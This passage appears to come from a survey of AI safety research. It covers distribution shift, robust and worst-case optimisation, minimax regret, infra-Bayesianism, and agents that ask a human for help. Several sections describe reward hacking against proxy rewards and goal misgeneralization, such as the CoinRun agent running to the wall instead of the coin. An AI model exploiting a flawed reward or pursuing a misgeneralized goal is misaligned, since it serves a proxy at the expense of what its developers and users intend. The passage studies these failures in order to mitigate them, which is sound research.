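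The equations also have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Steinhardt and Liang describe the corresponding case, where the only change at test time is that the meanings of "0" and "1" are swapped. Nobody can detect the swap from unlabelled data, so somebody has to know that the model is at least roughly aligned with the right labels.

### Reward models and changed objectives

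Reward models face distribution shift whenever a policy is trained against them, and some of these ideas also apply to them. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses an idea close to invariant prediction. It found that reward models for answers about images had learned shortcuts from the text alone, which worked on familiar data but failed elsewhere. Training that accounted for these shortcuts raised average accuracy across six shifted settings from 68.1% to 78.5%.

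Importance weighting reuses ratings of an old policy's responses by weighting each one by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, which developers can compute. The ratings become less informative as the new policy $\pi$ moves away from the old policy $\pi_0$. A set of $n$ rated responses from $\pi_0$ is about as informative as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ rated responses from $\pi$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. If scores are normally distributed and training with a KL penalty raises their average by $k$ standard deviations, this number equals $n e^{-k^2}$. A thousand rated responses are then equivalent to about 370 after a gain of one standard deviation, 18 after two and 0.1 after three, so developers need fresh ratings of the new policy's responses.

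Fresh ratings correct for the shift but not for the raters' errors. Suppose a confident answer has a true quality of 2, but raters score it 3 because they like confidence. A conformal interval calibrated on ratings might run from 2.8 to 3.2. Such intervals could meet their guarantee of containing 90% of all ratings and still never contain the true quality of a confident answer. Invariant risk minimisation would also keep the bias if every group of raters shared it, because the effect of confidence on ratings would then be as stable across groups as the effect of quality.

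Conformal methods need past errors, which are the differences between predictions and the truth. When the objective is wrong and nobody observes the true reward, these errors can't be calculated. Occasional observations would provide some. In the maths experiment of Rentschler and Roberts, the evaluator saw the true answer to as few as 1% of the problems. Checks at that rate would also let a developer run the online method. A million answers would give 10,000 checks, enough to keep the share of misses among the checked answers between 8.2% and 11.8%. If the checks were random and the system couldn't tell which answers would be checked, the share of misses among the unchecked answers would be about the same.

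The developer could then train on the lower end of each interval, a form of pessimism based on observed errors instead of disagreement between models. But the guarantee limits how often the true reward falls outside the interval but not how far outside it falls, so one answer in ten could still be disastrous.

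## Planning for the worst case in a set of possibilities

A limit on how often a system fails is not much help if a single failure could be disastrous. In worst-case planning, the designer lists what could happen, without assigning probabilities, and picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. The cautious robot in Lavaland chose its route this way.

In prediction, the possibilities are probability distributions over the cases a model might meet. If $\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ its loss on one case and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of distributions, distributionally robust optimisation looks for

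$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

One can think of the maximum as the choice of an imaginary adversary. Designers often let the adversary pick any distribution within a certain distance of the training data, and the type of distance determines which shifts they prepare for:

- Under total variation, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the probability wherever it does the most harm. A classifier that errs on 5% of cases then has a worst case of 15%.
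- A KL divergence of 0.1 nats gives a worst case of about 17%. But the adversary can only make existing kinds of case more or less common, because the divergence becomes infinite if it adds a new kind.
- Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It allows new inputs, as long as they resemble old ones.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that broad sets like these can make a model too pessimistic, because it is trained to handle implausible distributions. They build the set from known groups instead.

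### The worst group

Suppose 90% of cases belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one:

| Model | Error on common group | Error on rare group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 12% |

A is better when judged by the average, while B is better when judged by the worst group. If the adversary can mix the groups in any proportion, its best choice is always a single group, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

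Sagawa and colleagues tested group-robust training on images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well by classifying the background. The other two datasets were celebrity photographs, in which hair colour correlated with gender, and sentence pairs, in which negation words correlated with contradiction.

With the usual training settings, the method made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. The errors appeared only on new examples, so the method had hardly any worst-group loss to reduce during training.

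The method worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. For the images, this meant a heavy penalty on large weights, and for the sentences it meant stopping training early. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test data:

| Dataset | Ordinary, usual settings | Group-robust, usual settings | Ordinary, strong regularisation | Group-robust, strong regularisation |
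|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Celebrities | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

When a network can't fit everything, ordinary training puts the errors in the rare group, where they hardly affect the average. Group-robust training with strong regularisation lowered average accuracy by at most 1.3 points compared with ordinary training at the usual settings.

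Researchers must define the groups beforehand and label every training example with its group. The method doesn't protect against a misleading clue that nobody thought of, or against conditions missing from every group, such as a Boston winter when all the groups come from San Francisco's roads.

### Choosing a target instead of a distance

Few designers know how large a shift to expect, but many can say what error rate they would accept in normal conditions. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use such a target to set the weights of an ensemble. Let $R(q)$ be the ensemble's risk (its average loss) when the labels occur in proportions $q$, and let $q_0$ be the normal proportions. For a target risk $\tau$, the ensemble's fragility is the smallest $\kappa \geq 0$ for which

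$$R(q) \leq \tau + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) \quad \text{for every } q$$

The method picks the weights with the lowest fragility. The same rule can choose between models A and B if $q$ stands for the proportions of the two groups. A target of 7% excludes B, whose error is 8.4% before any shift. With a target of 10%, A's fragility is about 23 percentage points per nat and B's is about 0.9, so the rule chooses B.

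Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight open language models. When every test case came from the hardest class of film review, their ensemble classified 36.3% correctly, compared with 32.5% for group-robust weights and 28.3% for ordinary weights. When the task was classifying questions by type, the figures were 72.0%, 69.9% and 67.1%. Gains were smaller under natural shifts, with accuracy of 59.7% on the worst group of online comments, against 57.7% for the next best method, and 77.2% in the worst year of news headlines, against 77.0%. The theory covers only changes in how common each label is, and natural shifts usually involve other changes too.

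Choosing the target still requires judgement. On the film reviews, a stricter target gave better accuracy when there was no shift, and a looser one did so under severe shift. The new method beat group-robust weighting under severe shift only when the target was loose enough.

### Worst-case rewards

When the reward is uncertain, the set can contain reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the assumption of Laidlaw and colleagues that the proxy has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward over a base policy's behaviour. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function with that correlation. If $\Delta$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ is its chi-squared divergence from the base policy, the worst-case gain in true reward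 is

$$r\Delta - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, this guarantees a gain of 0.8, while the earlier bound guaranteed 0.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$, it gives −0.24, almost the same as the earlier −0.25. Planning for the worst reward is therefore in effect another penalty for leaving the base policy.

The formula applies only where the base policy sometimes goes. Anywhere else, the correlation doesn't limit the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad and the new policy has to stay away, even if the place is good. To reduce this caution, Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set that contained only weighted sums of known features. The resulting policy did best when the worst-case reward used those features, but its performance fell when they tested it with features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy.

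On the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the new policies did better in the worst case than those from the earlier method, and their true rewards were competitive. Liu and colleagues also found that measuring the divergence more carefully improved the earlier method. They chose $r$ by trying several values, and say there is no principled way to select it.

For an ensemble of $J$ reward models, the adversary can instead change how much weight each model's score gets. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an effective reward which, for equally weighted models, is

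$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the price the adversary pays for each nat of divergence from equal weights. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With $\beta = 1$, the earlier response that fooled one model, with scores of 8, 1, 0, 1 and 0, drops from a mean of 2.0 to 0.6, but the one that fooled all five keeps its score of about 3.

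### Robust preference training

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply worst-case planning to direct preference optimisation. They differ mainly in what the adversary may change. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets it change the comparison data as a whole, within a Wasserstein or KL distance. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets it change only the mix of prompts.

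*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary change only the raters' preferences, on the grounds that more data will reduce uncertainty about the prompts and responses but probably not about what people prefer. *TPO* (2026) allows shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together.

A small calculation shows what robustness to wrong labels does. Let $m$ be the lead that the policy gives to the preferred answer of a pair. If every rater preferred that answer, ordinary training would go on increasing $m$ without limit, because the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ never stops falling. If the adversary can flip 10% of the labels, the loss for a positive lead becomes

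$$-\log \sigma(m) + 0.1\,m$$

which is lowest at $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. *TPO* proves that its own robust loss keeps the lead from growing without limit in a similar way.

This helps against scattered mistakes, but a bias that raters share is harder to handle. Suppose raters pick the more confident of two equally good answers 73% of the time. If the adversary can change this share by 10 percentage points, it can't go below 63%, so the policy still learns to sound confident. If the adversary can change it by 25 points, the share can fall to 50%, and the bias has no effect. But then the policy also learns nothing from a genuine preference that raters express 70% of the time.

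### Minimax regret

Worst-case reward can make a planner too timid, because one bad possibility may decide everything. Regret instead compares each choice with the best one available in the same situation. For a policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, with $V$ for expected reward, it is

$$G(\pi, e) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', e) - V(\pi, e)$$

and the minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies it to the robot's choice in the lava example, between crossing one cell of unfamiliar terrain and taking a detour that costs 3:

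| Value of the unfamiliar cell | Reward, direct route | Reward, detour | Regret, direct route | Regret, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −3 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | −3 | 0 | 13 |

The detour again has the better worst-case reward, but the direct route has the smaller worst-case regret, 7 against 13, because a robot that avoids the cell could miss something good. A robot that minimises worst-case regret is therefore less cautious, but it will enter the cell even if the cell contains lava. If the designers ruled out the last row, the detour would also have the smaller worst-case regret.

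Regret is also more useful when one of the possible environments is hopeless. In a maze where a wall blocks the only way to the goal, every policy earns 0. If no reward is negative, every policy therefore has a worst-case reward of 0, however well it does in other mazes, and worst-case reward can't be used to choose between them. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in the blocked maze, so that maze doesn't affect which policy has the lowest worst-case regret.

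*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applied the idea to failures like the one in CoinRun, where the agent ran to the wall instead of the coin. In one of the paper's games, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one level in 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training that stops within 0.001 points of the optimum may therefore produce such a mouse.

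Minimax regret counts regret in rare levels as much as regret in common ones. The ideal policy can see the whole maze, so it has zero regret in every level, and the best possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within 0.001 of that optimum has regret of at most 0.001 in each level, so its average regret is also at most 0.001 in any later mix of these levels.

To approximate this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to search for levels where the agent's estimated regret was high, and trained the agent on them more often. The more advanced version also edited these levels to make similar ones. Regret depends on the best possible score, which the researchers either computed exactly or estimated using the highest score any agent had achieved on the level in training.

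With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the three games unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third game, 1% was enough. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% of such distinguishing levels. The version that edited levels and used exact maximum scores succeeded in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

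When it used estimated maximum scores, the same version did worse than ordinary training in a game where the mouse collected keys to open chests. Chests were rare in the levels that mattered, so agents seldom got a high score by chance and the program underestimated the regret. The method also can't work if no training level separates the two goals and the edits can't create one that does. The reward has to be correct in the unusual levels, so regret-based training addresses wrong goals learned from a correct reward, not reward misspecification.

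### Infra-Bayesianism

Robust optimisation usually starts from a set the designer has fixed. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent learn which set applies. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, they hold, like Demski, that an agent's hypotheses can't fully describe the world it is part of. But they argue that the agent may still learn some of the world's properties.

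A hypothesis in this theory is a set of distributions. For example, "every other bit is 0" stands for all distributions over sequences of bits that have this property. It can be true even if the agent has no idea how the other bits arise. The sets are convex, meaning that they include every mixture of their members. As *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains, adding the mixtures changes no decision, because a mixture can't have a lower expected value than its worst part. Given a convex set $C$ and a utility $U$, the agent chooses

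$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U]$$

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every play, in ways the agent can't predict. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per play. It doesn't switch even if the first machine keeps paying more, since that could change at any moment.

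Updating a set of possibilities on new evidence is harder than it looks. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, and the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

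After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in the first environment and costs nothing in the second. After heads, the two answers seem equally good, since each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But before the toss they were not equal:

| Answer planned for heads | Expected reward, first environment | Expected reward, second environment | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
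| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

To keep to the better plan, the agent has to remember how much the outcome that didn't occur contributed to the expected value in each environment, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The theory therefore gives each distribution $\mu$ a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and the agent evaluates a plan by $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[U] + b$ instead of the expected value alone.

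Diffractor and Vanessa now describe their original notation as obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb's text extends the theory to decisions over many steps and to environments that react to a prediction of the agent's behaviour, and discusses known bounds on regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of only one recommended action in each state and make no prediction about the other actions.

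These bounds guarantee less than ordinary ones. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier to match than the best choice in hindsight. An agent that had to learn the slot machines' ranges would only need to average about 0.4, even if better play could have earned 0.7. The theory still assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one set on the agent's list contains the truth.

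Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on two machines that paid 1 point with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the type of world as unknown, without a probability, while the Bayesian agents had a prior for it:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
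|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage from a badly wrong prior, but it did much worse than the Bayesian agent in a typical safe world. The regrets imply that each play of a trapped machine loses 9.6 points on average, while avoiding the better machine when it is safe loses 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which machine was better would therefore avoid it if the chance of a trap were above 4%. A 5% prior on a trap would probably have given about as much protection as the infra-Bayesian rule, with similar losses in safe worlds. The implementation also handles only small problems whose state doesn't change.

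### Drawing the set

None of these methods determines which possibilities belong in the set, but that choice can change which model is selected. Suppose a designer choosing between models A and B thinks the rare group could make up 5% to 15% of cases. At 15%, A errs on 7.7% of cases and B on 8.6%, so A has the better worst case. If the share could reach 30%, A's worst-case error rate is 13.4% and B's is 9.2%, so B is better. More training data would help estimate the group's share during the training period more precisely, but wouldn't show how much it might change afterwards.

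The worst-case rule can be unhelpful when the set of possibilities is too broad. If the set contains every distribution, the worst case for any imperfect classifier is a distribution made up only of inputs it gets wrong. All imperfect classifiers then have a worst-case error of 100%, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. For a robot that could find anything beyond its training area, following the rule usually means staying inside that area.

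Adding a single possibility to the set can also completely change a worst-case decision. A possibility with a probability of one in a million has little effect on an expected value unless the stakes are enormous, but it counts as much as any other in a worst-case calculation, so designers have to exclude far-fetched cases by hand. If they exclude the case that actually occurs, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and nothing in the calculation shows the mistake, just as a posterior can assign high probability to one hypothesis when all of them are false.

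Models A and B err equally often when the rare group makes up about 18% of cases, so the designer choosing between them can focus on whether the group's share could rise above 18%. Judging this is easier than assigning a probability to every possible share, and past changes in the share may provide the answer.

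## Asking for help when the hypotheses disagree

The designer who has to judge whether a rare group's share could rise above 18% may know somebody who can answer the question. Similarly, a system that can't tell which of its hypotheses is right often needs only a little more information, and it could ask for it instead of guessing or planning for the worst. To do that, it has to recognize when to ask, and the usual sign is that its hypotheses disagree.

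### Building the disagreement on purpose

If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that recognized backgrounds would fit the data as well as one that recognized animals. The members of an ordinary ensemble would probably all learn the simpler of the two, since they differ only through randomness in training. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train the members to differ.

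Their method, DivDis, needs labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. A single network has several output layers, called heads, and each head $f_i$ makes its own prediction. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(f_i)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps to predict the other. The last term is optional and keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that no head labels every new animal a cow.

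Mutual information works better here than a count of disagreements. Suppose both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds in a set of unlabelled photographs. If two heads both classify the background, the mutual information between their predictions is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If one head's answers were reversed, the two would disagree on every photograph, but their mutual information would still be 0.69 because both would still be using the background. The mutual information is zero when one head classifies the animal and the other classifies the background.

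A person then labels the few new photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the engineers keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the images of birds that Sagawa and colleagues had used, after removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. The background then predicted the label perfectly. Each method in the table had two predictors:

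| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels used to pick a member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both of its members had learned the background, so neither was a good choice. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. On a more natural shift, to tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the labelled data, it reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

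The results were weaker on the original celebrity photographs, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy. DivDis also depends on unlabelled data in which the clues sometimes indicate different labels. If the new photographs also showed every cow on grass, the heads could not become independent without misclassifying some of the animals. With two heads, the method may also find two misleading clues and miss the right one.

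### The same idea applied to goals

In the game CoinRun, the ambiguity is between two rewards, "go right" and "get the coin". Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors call their approach concept extrapolation, meaning that the agent extends the concepts it learned in training to new situations. In *CoinRun*, they describe an agent that trains with the coin at the right-hand wall, then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places and receives no reward there. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces a candidate reward corresponding to each goal.

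The agent can then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward. The person picks one, which gives the agent one bit of information, and the agent trains further on the chosen reward. The agent can also maximise the average of the two rewards without asking anyone, which is the kind of mixture Armstrong and Demski argued about.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
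|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Average of the two rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

In at least one level, the agent with the chosen reward turned back from the wall to fetch a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The algorithm is proprietary, Armstrong's company ran the test itself, and the test covered one simple game with two obvious candidate rewards. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

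### Asking too late

The agent in that experiment got its answer before it had to act. Trinh and Nguyen studied a CoinRun agent that must decide at each step whether to ask for help. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, acted as the expert and took over for one step whenever the first agent asked.

They first tried five signals based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action, such as whether its most likely action had an unusually low probability. All five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and nothing had happened, when it might already have passed the coin long before. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

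Detectors of unusual observations did better than the signals based on uncertainty, most clearly when they used the agent's internal features. But for the same number of questions, asking at random clearly outperformed those signals and roughly matched the detectors, perhaps because it brought in the expert early in the level. Gleave and Irving also got disappointing results when they used an ensemble's disagreement to choose comparisons for raters.

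To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and Nguyen trained two more policies on the test levels, solely to decide when to ask. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both did far better than asking at random, so some moments are better for asking than others. But finding them required training on the test levels, which designers usually can't do in advance.

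*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into a benchmark, YRC-Bench, with simulated experts in several kinds of environment. The agent trains without contact with the expert, then must decide when to hand over control in an environment that has changed.

### A pessimistic imitator

A designer can also build the decision to ask for help into the way a system combines its hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do this for a system that imitates a person, the demonstrator. The imitator keeps a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies and updates it only on actions the demonstrator chose. It then considers a set $\Pi_\alpha$ of leading hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and all the hypotheses ranked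 above it.

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks the demonstrator to act with the probability left over:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a)$$

As an example, take a car that imitates a trusted driver and meets an obstacle on the road. It has two hypotheses about what the driver would do, with posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%:

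| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Steer left | 30% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Steer right | 0% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Ask the driver | – | – | – | 40% |

If the first hypothesis is true, the driver never steers right, but the Bayesian average steers right 4% of the time. With the pessimistic imitator, the car steers only when the driver steers it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the second hypothesis stays in the leading set until its posterior probability falls below 5%. That happens as soon as the driver steers left or has braked in response to five questions in a row. From then on, the imitator follows the first hypothesis and stops asking.

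A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more careful because the imitator considers more hypotheses. If the demonstrator's true policy has prior probability $w$, that policy stays in the leading set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For example, if $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the probability is at least 99%.

Asking less and less would be no achievement if the imitator were often wrong, and being right would be trivial if it always asked. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore prove both that the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's and that the questions become rare. With $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ for the number of actions, their bound on the questions is

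$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the imitator must ask less and less often. The total number of questions may still be infinite. With three actions and the values above, the bound on the sum is about $7 \times 10^{15}$, which guarantees an average asking rate below 10% only after about $7 \times 10^{18}$ steps.

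The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation. It worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, who would leave if the choices clearly didn't fit their tastes. It had about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator, which included the true policy by design. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of about 490 questions for what would have been roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

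The guarantee on rare events follows from taking the minimum. As long as the true policy is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action. When we include the times the demonstrator acts in its place, the total probability of any action is at most $1 + \theta$ times what it would have been without the imitator. In the driving example, this factor is 1.4. Ten such steps, with no questions at any other time, would make a disaster at most $1.4^{10} \approx 29$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, and an event that the demonstrator would never cause would remain impossible.

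The formal theorem also covers an unknown number of questions. If a bad event within $t$ steps has probability $p$ under the demonstrator, and $s$ is the bound on the questions above, then for very small $p$ the event's probability under the imitator is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln 1/p)^3}$$

(This leaves out the small chance that the true policy drops out of the leading set.) The expression goes to zero with $p$, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 steps and the same values as before, it is useful only if $p$ is below about $e^{-19{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem is still important because, unlike earlier theory on imitation, it doesn't assume that the world restarts after each attempt. A sales representative who offends a client, for instance, can't start the relationship again.

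### A safer reference policy

Cohen and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty towards a Bayesian imitation may hardly constrain a system in new situations, propose the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy instead. When the person's true policy $\mu$ is in the leading set, the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ gives every action a probability no higher than $\mu$ does. For any policy $\pi$, therefore,

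$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \geq \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

and a policy that stays within a budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the real person. In the driving example, a policy that always steers right is only 3.2 nats from the Bayesian average, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, as it is from the driver. A policy that always brakes is 0.51 nats from the pessimistic imitator and 0.36 from the driver.

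When the leading hypotheses disagree about everything, every action has probability zero and no policy fits within the budget. The system must then be able to take no action, and Cohen and colleagues would ideally have a person ready to take over. They suggest giving zero utility to any sequence that ends early, so that the system acts whenever its budget allows.

Nobody has tested this on a language model, because there is no practical way to compute the leading set for a large network. An ensemble is the obvious substitute. Cohen and colleagues call it a possible step in the right direction, but without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses, they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible. In the experiment with birds, both members of the ordinary ensemble had probably learned to rely on the background, so disagreement between them would seldom have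 triggered a request for help. Heads trained to disagree might be a better substitute, but nobody has shown that they would cover every hypothesis that matters.

### Irreversible mistakes and a mentor

A Bayesian imitator needs a prior over whole policies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this prior with a measure of similarity. In each of a series of situations, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$. The overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these chances over all steps. The agent never observes the individual chances, since in real life one sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

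What lets the agent learn is an assumption called local generalization. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some number $L$

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If the mentor called an action right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is usually good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero, there are environments where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe but the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. With 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the agent must guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%,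 but over a million steps the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for standard methods to learn. The agent runs such a method, which occasionally asks the mentor a question at random, and compares the action the method proposes with the mentor's past answers. If the mentor has chosen that action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks. Each mistake then adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, even 100 mistakes add at most 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. The agent's regret is the amount by which its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's. As the planned number of steps $T$ grows, the agent can use a smaller $\varepsilon$, and both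 its regret and its rate of questions go to zero.

An agent that does nothing may avoid every catastrophe but still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) therefore extends the result to agents that must also earn a reward, in a world where some actions can't be undone. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to Heaven forever and the other to Hell. An agent with no other information can't learn which is which without risking Hell.

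Many earlier analyses would count an agent in Hell as successful, since no action there is better than another. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same state and compare their total rewards. They split the difference into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's situations and the loss from having ended up in worse situations. An algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe under every definition the assumption allows keeps both losses small. Its total loss of reward is at most $T + 1$ times its bound on catastrophic risk, so the average loss per step also vanishes.

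The agent becomes independent slowly when it needs many numbers to describe a situation. If there are $n$ of them, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Steps until the bound is 10% | Steps until the bound is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | $10^{202}$ | $10^{404}$ |

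These are worst-case figures, and a stock of earlier examples could reduce them a lot. Still, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between situations, full observation of the current state and a known class of policies that includes the mentor's.

### When no question comes

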